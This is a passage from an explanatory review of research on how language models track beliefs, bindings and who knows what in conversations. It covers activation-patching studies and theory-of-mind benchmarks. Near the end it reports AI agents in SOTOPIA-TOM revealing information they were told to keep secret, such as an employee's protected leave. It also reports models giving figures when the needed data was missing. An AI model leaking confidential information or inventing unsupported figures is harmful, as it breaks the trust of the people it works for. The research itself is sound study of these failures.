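To find where the model makes the choice, the researchers took a vector from a separate text about a different object and colour, such as one in which Ben believes a bowl is green. They copied a few of the vector's directions into the last token of "The cup is", which the model would otherwise complete with "red". The answer should become "green" if those directions carried a colour, or "blue", the colour Anna believes the cup to be, if they carried only the choice of belief over fact. It was "blue" in every test. In the reverse experiment, a vector from a factual text changed answers about Anna's belief to "red". As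 with "beer" in the lookback experiments, the model's answer did not come from the text that supplied the vector.

The belief router and the factual router are separate subspaces. When the researchers used either one for the other's job, it had less than 30% of its usual effect, the limit they had set before testing Mistral and OLMo-2. In OLMo-2-7B, deleting the belief router from an ordinary run, with nothing copied in, reduced accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero, and deleting the factual router reduced accuracy on factual questions from 100% to 2%. Deleting eight random directions had almost no effect.

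In one control, the researchers copied the belief router into questions that already asked about a belief. This should not have affected the answers, but it sometimes disrupted them in the Qwen models. The researchers suspect that the copied vectors differ slightly from those the model normally produces there.

Preliminary results suggest that a question about what Tom thinks Omar believes would use the same value slot as a question about what Omar believes, but would have its own router. The evidence for each of these two findings comes from a single model.

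### Reported speech and other contexts

Steele and colleagues then asked whether models need a different router for each kind of sentence that departs from present fact. They used nine kinds: paintings, beliefs, dreams, films, hypotheticals, possibilities, reported speech and two kinds about the past.

For the main test, they trained a subspace on one kind of context and used it unchanged on others. For example, a subspace that controlled the colour in "if things were different, the flower would be white" also changed answers about what Alice believes and about yesterday. To measure how far this went, they compared the proportion of answers that changed with two reference points:

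transfer = (other kind − random) / (same kind − random)

Suppose a random subspace changes 33% of answers, one trained on the same kind of context changes 100%, and one trained on another kind changes 82%. The transfer is (82 − 33) / (100 − 33), or about 0.73. Average transfer was 0.73 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 for Pythia-2.8b and 0.71 for Falcon3-3B. The researchers decided beforehand to count 0.7 or more as a shared mechanism. Falcon3-3B only just meets that threshold, with results ranging from 0.66 to 0.74 across three runs.

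This appears to conflict with the separate routers for belief and fact. The researchers propose that the sharing occurs among contexts the text has to mark, such as beliefs and paintings, while present reality is the default. They have not tested whether two marked contexts, such as a belief and a painting, have separate routers when both appear in the same text.

Another reason for caution is that the transfer experiments used models of about 3B parameters. In the belief experiments, a model of that size could not reliably keep track of a belief that conflicted with a fact. A model may therefore have a shared subspace but use it poorly. The researchers did not test transfer across kinds of context in larger models.

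The evidence about reported speech is thinner. When a text gave one colour as fact and another as something a person had said, a probe could recover the reported colour later in the text. Across the nine kinds of sentence, probes recovered the second colour 89–95% of the time with fixed wording and 69–84% with varied wording, compared with 25% by chance. The model's representations of reported speech also resembled those of belief more than those of paintings or the past, so a probe trained to recognise either speech or belief largely recognised the other. In a separate test that examined only the model's answers, a capable model almost perfectly distinguished what someone "once said" from the alternative.

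But the researchers name five kinds of context in their transfer test (possibility, time, belief, fiction and hypotheticals), and reported speech is not among them. They have shown that the information for reported speech is present and resembles the information for belief, but not that the shared router controls it. Separating speech from fact would also not be enough for speaker attribution. If Tom says the budget is £90,000 and Lena says it is £100,000, both figures are reported speech, so a model still has to connect each one to the right person.

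The researchers also tested whether models mix up contexts as the number of contexts grows. A swap error occurs when a model gives a value that belongs to a different context, such as the painted colour in answer to a question about the real one. GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B and Gemini 2.5 made no swap errors with up to eight contexts. In another test, several large models tracked eight objects with two values each, also without swap errors. Qwen2.5-3B scored 95% with one context, 85% with three and about 90% with four, so its score did not decline steadily. Pythia-2.8b was close to chance even with one context, so its score could not fall much further. Because the larger models scored perfectly throughout, the tests don't show how many contexts it would take to confuse them.

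Performance varied more when models had to derive a value from a rule. With eight objects, the strongest models scored 90–100% on derived values, and Llama-8B scored 31%.

Another experiment suggests that a model may report a value correctly and still act on a different one. The text gave an object's colour and a rule that blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. In Qwen2.5-3B, one subspace changed the colour the model reported but never the recipient it chose. Another changed the recipient every time but the reported colour in only 32% of cases. The separation was less complete in Falcon3-3B, where the first subspace also changed the recipient about half the time. If larger models work similarly, an assistant's accurate summary of a request for a file would be weak evidence that it will send the right one.

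### Could the search create what it finds?

Like the mask in the CausalToM experiments, DAS might find directions that the model does not normally use. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, for any algorithm that solves the same task as a network, some transformation of the network's activations will make it appear to implement that algorithm. Without limits on the search, finding such a match is therefore not evidence that the network uses the algorithm.

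The main assumption is that different inputs produce different activations. A flexible enough transformation can then work like a lookup table that identifies which texts the two vectors came from and supplies whatever activation makes the network give the predicted answer. In that case, the transformation implements the algorithm, with little contribution from the network.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They used a task in which Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it away, and the model must name Juana as the recipient. Using a complex transformation, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained language models with random parameters. In another experiment, the transformation failed on names that had not appeared during the search.

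In both preprints, Steele and colleagues reply that they searched only linear subspaces, which the proof does not cover, and compared every effect with that of random subspaces. They also argue that an artificial fit would be unlikely to produce the wider pattern, in which stated and inferred beliefs share a slot and the routers for belief and fact are not interchangeable.

Allowing only linear maps helps but is not enough, because Sutter and colleagues found that even linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself could. Testing on new items is also weaker evidence when the items come from the same few templates and colours. Steele and colleagues' deletion experiment on OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B is better evidence because they copied nothing into the model.

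### How the slot and router relate to the lookback

Steele and colleagues treat the lookback as one way of filling the value slot. In their account, the model uses a lookback to infer a character's belief from what the character saw, then writes the result into the slot. A stated belief goes there directly. They take the lookback from Prakash and colleagues, and their own evidence for this step is that answers change when the text changes who saw what. They leave locating the lookback inside their models to future work.

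They also suggest that the router may be similar to the pointer in a lookback, since both appear when the model processes a question and both determine what it retrieves. To test this, they would have to intervene on the queries and keys of attention heads, but so far they have changed only the residual stream. Both teams have studied versions of Qwen2.5-14B, so that model would be a natural choice for both sets of experiments.

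### Separate heads for belief and fact

In the experiments so far, the text supplied both the belief and the fact. Often the text contains only the belief, and the model knows the fact from training. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Mechanist*. Mechanist is a system of AI agents that proposes hypotheses about how models work and tests them with experiments, while people set the goals. Human experts graded its attempts to reproduce findings from 16 published papers, and its average scores on four aspects of reliability were 83–92%.

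In one example, James believes that the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, but it is in New Jersey. A model can make two errors. It may answer "Los Angeles" when asked where the final is, treating James's belief as fact. It may also answer "New Jersey" when asked what James believes, substituting its own knowledge for his belief.

The system ranked attention heads by how strongly small changes to their parameters would affect each kind of answer, then set the output of the top heads to zero. In Pythia-1B, removing one head in layer 4 reduced accuracy on belief questions from 86% to 34% and on factual questions from 78% to 71%. Removing three heads in later layers reduced factual accuracy from 78% to 21% and raised belief accuracy to 100%. Removing random heads changed little. Each question had two possible answers, so scores well below 50% mean the model had begun to prefer the competing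 answer, as it would if the removed heads normally suppressed that answer.

The system found comparable heads in OLMo and Qwen2.5 models. In larger models, the factual answers depended on more heads, up to 25 in Pythia-2.8B. These heads might read from or write to the subspaces that Steele and colleagues describe, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

They also used the heads to correct errors. A probe identified the kind of question, and the system amplified the matching heads. Accuracy rose by 15.3 percentage points in Pythia-410M, 8.8 in Pythia-1B and 3.5 in Pythia-2.8B. These gains were larger than those from telling the model in the prompt which kind of answer to give. However, the largest gain came in the smallest model, where the system had failed to isolate the heads cleanly, which makes it harder to attribute the improvement to the mechanism.

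The researchers could examine only the answers of commercial models, and nearly all of these models' errors were of the second kind. GPT-5.4 answered every factual question correctly but reported the other person's belief correctly only 49% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported it correctly 55% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 69%. These figures come from multiple-choice stress tests on facts the models already knew, so they don't measure the error rate in ordinary email. In a summary, the same error would correct a colleague's mistake without saying so and attribute to them a claim they never made.

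## How lookup changes as more people appear

The lookback experiments used stories with two or three characters, but meetings and group chats often include more people. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger study texts with up to 20 groups, such as 20 people who each love a different food.

Their work revises an earlier account of binding. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave models short texts that placed, for example, Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They proposed that the model adds the same abstract tag, called a binding ID, to the vectors for "Alice" and "France", and a different ID to those for "Bob" and "Thailand". In this account, when a question mentions Bob, the model retrieves the country whose tag matches his.

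To test this, they estimated the difference between the two tags and used it to swap the tags on the two countries. LLaMA-30B's accuracy fell from 99–100% to 0–3%, as it would if the model now matched Alice with Thailand. Swapping the tags on the names as well restored the original matches, and accuracy returned to 97–99%. The researchers also altered the model's position information so that the two countries in effect traded places. The answers barely changed, so the model was matching tags rather than locations. These tests don't show how a model chooses the tags, but the ordering IDs that Dai and colleagues found suggest that it numbers items as they appear.

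### Three ways to find an answer

Suppose the text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea" and the question is what Tim loves. In positional retrieval, the model works out that Tim is in the fourth group and returns that group's food or drink. In lexical retrieval, it looks for the group that contains "Tim". In reflexive retrieval, it follows a direct pointer to "tea".

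The reflexive route lets a model answer "Who loves tea?" after reading that Tim loves tea. A token can draw only on earlier tokens, so the vector for "Tim" contains nothing about tea, and a search for "tea" among the names would fail. But when the model reaches "tea", before the question appears, it can store a pointer back to "Tim" there. When the question mentions "tea" again, the model retrieves the pointer and follows it to "Tim".

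All three routes normally lead to the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues paired the text with a second one: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" They copied the final token's vector from the second run into the first, at the last layer before the model retrieves an answer. The result depends on what the vector contains:

| Route | What the copied vector contains | Answer in the first text |
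|---|---|---|
| Positional | "second group" | jam |
| Lexical | "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to "pie" | pie |

If the swap has no effect, the model still answers "tea".

Since "pie" is also the correct answer to the second text, the vector might already have contained the answer itself rather than a pointer to it. The researchers checked by replacing "pie" in the second text with "cod", which does not appear in the first. The model did not answer "cod", but it did when they swapped the vector one layer later. So the vector at the earlier layer contained a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the first text.

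### From 3 groups to 20

The researchers tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. All nine answered questions about objects in boxes and about musicians who each played one kind of music on one instrument. Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B also did eight other tasks, on subjects such as sports, transport and laboratory experiments.

With 20 groups, positional retrieval determined the answer when the copied vector referred to a group near the beginning or end of the list. For groups in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of Gemma-2-2B's answers. Many other answers matched none of the three predictions but came from groups close to the one positional retrieval would have produced. For instance, a vector that encodes "tenth" might lead to the item from the ninth or eleventh group.

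The researchers repeated the test on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B with every number of groups from 3 to 20. As the list grew, positional retrieval became weaker in the middle of it. To separate the effect of more groups from that of longer text, they padded the shorter texts to the length of the 20-group text. The results changed only slightly, so the number of groups matters more than the number of words.

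The route that compensates depends on word order. All nine models relied more on the reflexive route when the answer was the first item in its group, as in "Who loves tea?", and more on the lexical route when the answer came last.

*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) offers an explanation for the blurring in the middle. Zhou measured how the final token's vector changes when a question switches from one fact in a list to another, then averaged the change over many lists. Adding this average to a question about a new list of four facts made Qwen2.5-7B answer with the intended fact 84% of the time, Gemma-3-4B 54% and Llama-3.1-8B 36%. Random changes of the same size almost never worked. The vectors for later places in a list lie closer together than those for the first, so a small error can more easily lead to a neighbouring fact.

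Zhou's conclusion that models find a fact by its order of mention, and not by the name in the question, is stronger than the evidence from longer lists supports. Zhou's transfer tests used only four facts, and positional retrieval works best in short lists.

### Predicting the mixture

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three routes in a formula that gives each group *i* a score:

*Y*ᵢ = *w*pos · *N*(*i*; *p*, σ²) + *w*lex · [*i* = *l*] + *w*ref · [*i* = *r*]

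Here *p*, *l* and *r* are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to. Each square bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive signals each add to the score of only one group. *N* is a bell curve centred on *p*, so the positional signal also raises the scores of neighbouring groups. The researchers fitted the weights *w* and the curve's width, σ, to the model's behaviour. The width varies with *p*, and the lexical and reflexive weights vary with *l* and *r*.

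On swaps not used for fitting, the formula's probabilities scored 0.95 for similarity to Gemma-2-2B's, where 1 means identical distributions. A version with only the positional signal, aimed at exactly one group, scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 from giving every group the same probability. Keeping all three signals but replacing the bell curve with a single group gave 0.85. Results for Qwen2.5-7B were similar, at 0.92–0.95.

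The abstract's main result, "95% agreement", compares probabilities averaged over 150 swaps, so it is not the share of individual answers that the formula predicts. The swaps also made the three signals conflict, whereas in ordinary text they agree. When the researchers aligned the positional signal with one of the other two, the model consistently gave the answer those two signals shared.

The researchers then put filler between the groups, such as "this is a known fact". In Gemma-2-2B, the mixture stayed much the same even when the filler made the text ten times as long. With more filler, the lexical signal weakened and the positional signal blurred further. At 10,000 tokens, the positional information had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. The researchers suggest this might help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long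 inputs.

A long email thread would probably be harder because each new message can add people, requests and references to earlier messages, whereas the researchers chose filler that gave the model nothing to track.

### An illustration: ten requests in a meeting

In this invented meeting, ten people each make one request.

| Place | Person | Request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aisha | agenda |
| 2 | Ben | parking permits |
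| 3 | Chloe | sales figures |
| 4 | Daniel | new laptop |
| 5 | Elena | client list |
| 6 | Farah | floor plan |
| 7 | George | invoice |
| 8 | Hana | press release |
| 9 | Ivan | training budget |
| 10 | Julia | holiday rota |

A user asks the model who wanted the sixth item, the floor plan. Positional retrieval finds the floor plan in the sixth group and returns the sixth person, Farah. Because the positional signal is blurred in the middle of a list, this retrieval might also favour Elena or George.

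Lexical retrieval looks for a person whose vector contains "floor plan". In the transcript line "Farah: I need the floor plan", Farah's name comes before the request, so her vector doesn't contain "floor plan". The answer therefore probably depends mostly on reflexive retrieval, which uses the pointer to "Farah" stored at "floor plan". Lexical retrieval would find her if the minutes read "Floor plan, requested by Farah".

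Copying a vector from one run into another would show which route the model used. Suppose that in a second meeting Ben speaks eighth and asks for the client list, and the model is asked who wanted it. If researchers copied the final token's vector from this run into the run on the first meeting, positional retrieval would give Hana, who spoke eighth in the first meeting. Lexical retrieval would give Elena, who asked for the client list there, and reflexive retrieval would give Ben.

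### Shared names and shared requests

Now suppose that the sixth speaker is also called Ben. "What did Ben ask for?" matches two groups, and a model might report only the parking permits or attribute both requests to one person. Reflexive retrieval may not help, because its pointer seems to follow the word and not its location. In the swaps, the pointer found "pie" even though the word was in the second group of one text and the third group of the other. Such a pointer would not distinguish one "Ben" from another. Positional retrieval could distinguish the two Bens, but it is least reliable in the middle of the list.

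If Chloe and Farah both ask for the floor plan, the correct answer includes both names. "Floor plan" then occurs in two groups, and the pointer in each leads to a different person. A model that followed only one pointer would leave the other person out of the summary. The study did not test this case, since every name and object in its texts was distinct, so these are inferences from how the routes work.

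A joint request in one sentence may work differently. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third person but belongs to the second fact. Zhou found that in 96–99% of such cases, the model's state at the question was closer to the state for the second fact than to the state for the third name. A model might therefore treat "Chloe and Farah need the floor plan" as one entry with two people.

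How well a model handles similar names may also depend on its design. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) applied the same kind of swap to 22 models, using texts with 20 groups each. Thirteen of the models apply rotary positional encoding, which adds information about token positions to attention, in the same way at every layer. The other nine, including the newer Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 models, vary it between layers. Among answers that matched one of the three routes, the positional route accounted for 65% in Qwen2.5-72B and 22% in the 2B Gemma 4 model. All the models in *Mixing Mechanisms* apply the encoding uniformly across layers, so its proportions may not hold for newer designs.

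Enouen and Galhotra also compared three small models trained with the same settings. Removing positional encoding from the layers that can attend to the whole text halved the ratio of positional to other retrieval. Models of this kind were better at finding several relevant items in a long text but worse at distinguishing similar search terms. Two colleagues called Ben would be an extreme case.

Models can lose track of who did what when one sentence combines two people's actions, even if their names are different. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) tested whether models given texts such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks" knew what Bob prepares. Qwen3-32B did little better than chance, and larger open models often failed. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently. Most models were nearly perfect when each statement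 had its own sentence. Meeting minutes often combine actions in one sentence, as in "Ben drafted and Chloe approved the budget."

### Repeated speakers and withdrawn requests

Each person in the *Mixing Mechanisms* texts appears once, but Farah might speak a dozen times in a meeting, so her place among the speakers would not identify a particular statement. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* found separate indices for an entity and a relation, which partly solves this problem. But each combination of the two had only one value in its texts. If Farah asks for the floor plan and later for a laptop, both requests have the same person and relation, so those indices alone would not separate them.

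As the number of statements grows, a model also has more links to keep track of. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026), a company preprint, tested open models by giving them lists of paired names and tasks, followed by distracting text and a question about one name. It measured how many pairs it took for recall to fall halfway from its single-pair level to chance. Among 29 models with up to 12 billion parameters, the number ranged from 3 to at least 24. The median was 3 for models trained with pre-2023 methods and 16 for newer ones. Ten requests would overload many of the older models, but these results are weak evidence about today's much larger assistants.

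A wrong answer does not always mean the model has lost the link. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) used eight pairs and trained probes to read the correct task from the model's vectors. On wrong answers, the median probe accuracy was 29%, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight tasks. Moving the vector towards the probe's answer raised the accuracy of all eight models tested, by an average of 17 percentage points. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reported a probe accuracy of 73% on wrong answers from the larger gpt-oss-20B. However, on a sample of errors from late in training, it found no evidence that the final hidden state contained more information than the model's scores for the possible answers.

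The probes largely failed when a later instruction replaced an earlier pair. In Pythia-1.4B, their accuracy on wrong answers was close to the guessing baseline. Telling the model that later instructions override earlier ones did not help. It answered 22% of questions correctly with the rule and 25% without it. A replacement resembles a request that someone changes during a meeting. If Farah withdraws her request for the floor plan instead of changing it, a summary should not list it as something she still needs. *Mixing Mechanisms* did not test replacements or withdrawals.

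## Conversations in which people leave and return

Suppose George is out of the room when Farah withdraws her request for the floor plan. He still thinks she needs it, and an assistant that writes to him should take that into account. Researchers test whether models can follow changes like this by using conversations in which people leave, miss something and come back.

Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023) introduced *FANToM*, which they believe was the first benchmark (a fixed set of questions for comparing models) to test language models' theory of mind through conversations. It has 256 conversations and about 10,000 questions. In each conversation, people who have just met make small talk about a topic such as pets. Two or three people start talking, and people join or leave as the subject shifts, with up to five present at once. Anyone who leaves gives a reason, such as an expiring parking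 meter. The others keep talking, and the absent person later returns without knowing what they discussed.

InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, wrote the conversations in FANToM from templates that fixed who left and when. The speakers never comment on who knows what, so a model being tested has to infer it from when people leave and return. Written stories often include this information, for instance that Carlos did not see someone move the apple.

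### Six questions about one missed fact

In one conversation, Kailey goes to get coffee. While she is away, Linda tells David and Sally that her dog is a golden retriever. The researchers start from a factual question, "What is the breed of Linda's dog?", and turn it into six questions about what people know:

| Type of question | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief, in the model's own words | What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? | She does not know |
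| Belief, with two options | The same question, with "golden retriever" and "does not know" as options | She does not know |
| Who can answer, as a list | Who knows the correct answer to the factual question? | Linda, David, Sally |
| Who can answer, yes or no | Does David know the correct answer? | Yes |
| Who has the information, as a list | Who knows that Linda has a golden retriever? | Linda, David, Sally |
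| Who has the information, yes or no | Does Sally know this? | Yes |

To answer the questions about who can answer, the model has to find the breed in the conversation and then work out who heard it. The prompt already includes the breed in the questions about who has the information, so the model only has to work out who heard it.

Sometimes the correct answer is a specific mistaken belief rather than "does not know". In another conversation, Gina is away when Anna says she got through hard workouts by remembering why she wanted to get fit. After Gina returns, Anna mentions that upbeat songs help her. According to the answer key, Gina believes that Anna motivated herself with upbeat songs. That guess is plausible, but a careful reader might say that Gina has no firm view. Crowd workers checked the two-option belief questions, and the researchers removed the roughly 8.6% of question sets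 that the workers marked as wrong.

### Why one right answer is not enough

All six questions depend on who heard Linda, so a model that has worked this out should answer all of them correctly. A model that hasn't can still get some right. It has an even chance of guessing a yes-or-no question, and it would often be right on the belief questions if it habitually chose "does not know". If it then lists Kailey among the people who know the breed, its answers contradict each other. Kim and colleagues call such partial success "illusory" theory of mind, so they report how often a model answers every question in a set correctly. A list counts as correct only if it names everyone who knows and nobody else.

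FANToM also uses wrong answers that share more words with the conversation than the right answers do. For example, "golden retriever" appears in the dialogue, so a model that matches words will tend to answer that Kailey believes the dog is a golden retriever.

Eleven student volunteers got 28 of 32 sets (87.5%) entirely right. They answered only the two-option belief question and the two list questions, whereas the models also had to answer the yes-or-no questions. The best model not trained on FANToM, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, got 12.3% of sets right when given only the relevant part of the conversation. Telling it to think step by step raised this to 26.6%, but with the full conversation it got only 15.4%.

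Scores for single questions are much higher. The same GPT-4 answered 73.3% of the two-option belief questions correctly without step-by-step reasoning, but only about 37% of the list questions. The researchers also trained a smaller model, Flan-T5-XL, on FANToM conversations and tested it on new topics. It reached 93.4% on the two-option belief questions, almost matching the volunteers' 93.8%. From that score alone, one would conclude that training had closed the gap, but the model answered every question correctly in only 53.7% of sets.

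When models made mistakes in the lists, they more often included someone who had missed the information than left out someone who had heard it. With step-by-step reasoning, models wrongly included people less often, but most models wrongly left people out more often. Good reading comprehension did not prevent these errors. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored highest on the factual questions, yet it answered only 29.3% of the belief questions correctly when it had to answer in its own words.

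These models are now three years old. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) compared reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, with models that answer directly. The reasoning models did significantly better than most of the others on most benchmarks, although GPT-4o sometimes matched them. The difference was largest on FANToM. The paper suggests this is because FANToM counts a set of questions as correct only if every answer is right, which magnifies small differences in reliability. For example, if errors are independent, a model that answers each question correctly 90% of the time would get all five questions in a set right 59% of the time, while a model with 98% accuracy per question would do so 90% of the time. Distilled models, which are small models trained on the output of larger ones, did much worse on FANToM than the other reasoning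 models, and the study found no satisfactory explanation.

### Noticing who heard, and inferring what they believe

A model that answers that Kailey knows the breed may have failed to track her absence, or it may have tracked it and still credited her with the information. *Perceptions to Beliefs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2024) separates these possibilities with Percept-FANToM, in which every utterance is labelled with the people who heard it. In one conversation, Gianna leaves to change clothes and Sara then asks Javier whether he has tried training Bruno, so the label for that question names only Sara and Javier.

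The researchers first gave eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, conversations without the labels and asked who had heard each utterance. The models answered correctly for 92.6% of utterances on average, and did almost equally well whether or not the returning character had caught up on what they missed.

Next, the researchers gave the models the correct labels and asked the FANToM questions. The labels barely helped, and the models still did worse when a character had missed something. The models therefore failed mainly at inferring beliefs from what people had heard. Jung and colleagues attribute this partly to weak inhibitory control, meaning the models had trouble setting aside information irrelevant to the character's view.

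The 92.6% average makes noticing look easier than it is. A model with that chance of labelling each utterance correctly, and with independent errors, would get every label right in a 14-utterance conversation only about a third of the time. The second experiment avoids this problem by giving the models correct labels.

Jung and colleagues used these findings to design a remedy called PercepToM. The model first labels who heard each utterance. A simple program then removes everything the character missed, and the model answers the question from what is left. In Kailey's case, the program removes the mention of the golden retriever. PercepToM improved the models' performance, especially on false beliefs. Labeling is easier in email because recipient lists show who received each message. According to Prakash and colleagues, the visibility lookback plays a similar role in short stories, but it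 adds what a character saw instead of removing what the character missed.

### Figures that change while someone is away

FANToM's questions are mostly about facts from one part of a conversation. But in a budget meeting, someone's belief about the total may depend on several changes, only some of which they heard. *DIAMONDs* (Ghosh, Koupaee and colleagues, 2025) contains 584 such conversations, each with four to seven participants, and 3,786 questions about them.

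In one example, a group plans a science fair. Alex needs 15 handouts at $2 each, and Chen needs six motors at $20 each. While Chen is away, Alex raises the number of handouts to 20. Chen later asks for two more motors. If these were the only costs, the group would need 20 × 2 + 8 × 20 = $200. Chen doesn't know about the extra handouts, so he would calculate 15 × 2 + 8 × 20 = $190. Neither total appears in the conversation, so a model has to calculate the answer rather than copy it.

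To keep the figures consistent, the researchers created each conversation in stages. A language model wrote a word problem and a list of changes to its quantities. The researchers randomly selected who would leave, announce a change and return, which gave them a record of what each person had heard. Two language models then solved the problem separately. If their answers differed, the researchers showed each model the other's solution and had both try again, discarding the item if the answers still differed. After this check, a model turned the script into dialogue. Graduate students who checked a sample of 66 judged 91.1% of the answers valid.

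The researchers told the models to reason step by step and gave them five rounds to review and revise their answers. The table compares questions about the true total with questions about one participant's view of it. An answer counted as correct if it was within 2% of the right figure.

| Model | True total | View of a participant who heard everything relevant | View of a participant who missed a change |
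|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.0% | 78.4% | 28.1% |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 54.8% | 21.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 69.2% | 51.6% | 21.7% |

Claude did almost as well when asked for the view of a fully informed participant as when asked for the true total, so neither arithmetic nor the mention of a participant explains its low score in the last column. It struggled when it had to leave out a change in the text that the participant had not heard, the same weakness that Jung and colleagues found. GPT-4o and Llama had this weakness too, and they also lost 18–19 points when asked for the view of a participant who had heard everything. Faulty answers in the benchmark are too rare to explain a drop of 50 points.

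Adding irrelevant figures reduced Claude's accuracy on participants' views from 55.1% to 50.5% overall. When the researchers removed information needed to calculate the true total, Claude identified the question as unanswerable in 63.8% of cases and Llama in 73.9%. In the rest, the models typically gave an answer anyway. A meeting summary produced this way could include a figure that nobody had agreed.

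### Could a model pass by a shortcut?

As with the Sally-Anne test, a model that passes may be relying on a familiar story or a pattern in the wording. Tomer Ullman raised this objection in 2023, and Natalie Shapira and colleagues raised a similar one. They found that small changes to the stories could make models fail. For example, if Sally watches through a window as Anne moves the marble from the basket to the box, Sally should look in the box, but a model that has learned the usual ending may still answer "the basket".

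Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with items designed to rule out some of these shortcuts. In each passage, one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it, and the text mentions both locations twice. The researchers wrote 12 scenarios in 16 versions each, for 192 passages. The versions varied whether the first character was present for the move, which location the text mentioned first and which it mentioned last, so a model that always named the location mentioned last would be right only half the time.

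The models completed a sentence such as "John looks for the book in the". Trott and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two locations:

log odds = log *P*(original location) − log *P*(new location)

If a model gives "box", the original location, a probability of 0.2 and "basket" a probability of 0.1, the log odds are log 2, or about 0.69. A positive number means the model gives "box" a higher probability than "basket". If the model tracks what John knows, the number should be higher when John missed the move than when he saw it.

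This was true of 14 of the 41 models, after a correction for the number of tests. The order of the locations cannot explain the difference, because it was balanced across the two conditions. So the strongest version of the objection, that models only follow surface patterns, does not fit these 14. However, a model can shift its probabilities in the right direction and still favour the wrong location. The best models chose the correct location 74.5% of the time and the average model 56.4%, compared with 82.7% for the 613 people in an earlier experiment with the same passages.

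Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points with each tenfold increase in model size. The main comparison included models of up to about 32 billion parameters, which completed the sentence without reasoning first, so the results give only a limited idea of what today's largest assistants can do.

The study also found that both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief when the last sentence used a verb such as "thinks" than when it described where the character looked. People commonly use "thinks" when the thought may be wrong, so the verb itself may hint at the answer. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) followed OLMo 2 13B and the Pythia models through training. Their accuracy on false beliefs improved, but the bias towards false beliefs after "thinks" did not disappear during OLMo's later stages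 of training.

This matters for questions like "What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is?", where the verb alone might push a model towards the right answer. It is less of a problem when the correct answer to the same wording depends on who was present, as in Trott and colleagues' passages.

### Sharing information with the right people

When an assistant writes to people, it also has to consider what they have heard, as with Priya and the budget cut. YS, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *SOTOPIA-TOM*, where three to five AI agents, all running on the same model, talk to one another as colleagues. In one of the 160 scenarios, a manager, an HR officer and a finance officer plan layoffs. The HR officer knows that one employee is on protected leave and must not reveal it.

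The agents can post messages to the whole group or send them privately to chosen colleagues. Each agent receives a list of facts it may share, with labels marking those it may share only in private, and a list of facts it must keep secret. It also receives a guide to who is likely to know what, but no list of questions to ask, so it has to work out from its goal what information it lacks.

GPT-5.2 judged the transcripts on whether the agents shared what they should, asked the right colleague for missing information, learned it quickly and kept secrets. The researchers combined these scores into one number between 0 and 1, using a geometric mean so that a very low score on one measure pulls down the whole result. Two of the researchers checked the judge's decisions in 30 transcripts and found 94.7% correct.

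With basic instructions, GPT-5 scored 0.53 and GPT-4o scored 0.15. The highest score for any model and method was 0.62, from GPT-5 with extra prompting. Asking questions was the weakest skill. GPT-5 scored 0.75 for sharing information and 0.22 for requesting it. Across all models and methods, agents never asked at all in 79.8% of the cases where they failed to request something properly. Most useful exchanges took place in the first four rounds, after which the agents tended to repeat themselves.

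An agent can keep secrets by saying very little, which is one reason to measure sharing and secrecy together. DeepSeek-R1 had a privacy violation rate of 1.5%, well below GPT-5's 8.1%, but its combined score for sharing and secrecy was only 0.24. Part of that difference arose because DeepSeek-R1 sometimes used the wrong output format or addressed messages to the wrong names.

The researchers then had each agent keep a running record of what every colleague knew, did not know and wanted. GPT-4o's combined score rose from 0.15 to 0.40, and its rate of privacy violations fell from 9.2% to 2.7%. To check whether any record would help as much, they also tried one of the same size that covered only the agent's own plans. With that record, GPT-4o scored 0.33 and its violation rate was 7.1%. Tracking colleagues therefore helped more than taking notes alone, particularly with secrecy. The exception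 was asking questions, where GPT-4o scored higher with notes about its own plans (0.33) than with notes about its colleagues (0.27).

The researchers did not test the agents' beliefs separately, so these results do not establish that the agents knew something and failed to act on it. When the HR officer revealed the employee's leave to the whole group, the model may have lost track of who would see the message, or it may have known and sent it anyway. The written record could have helped in either case.

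### Giving each role only what it needs

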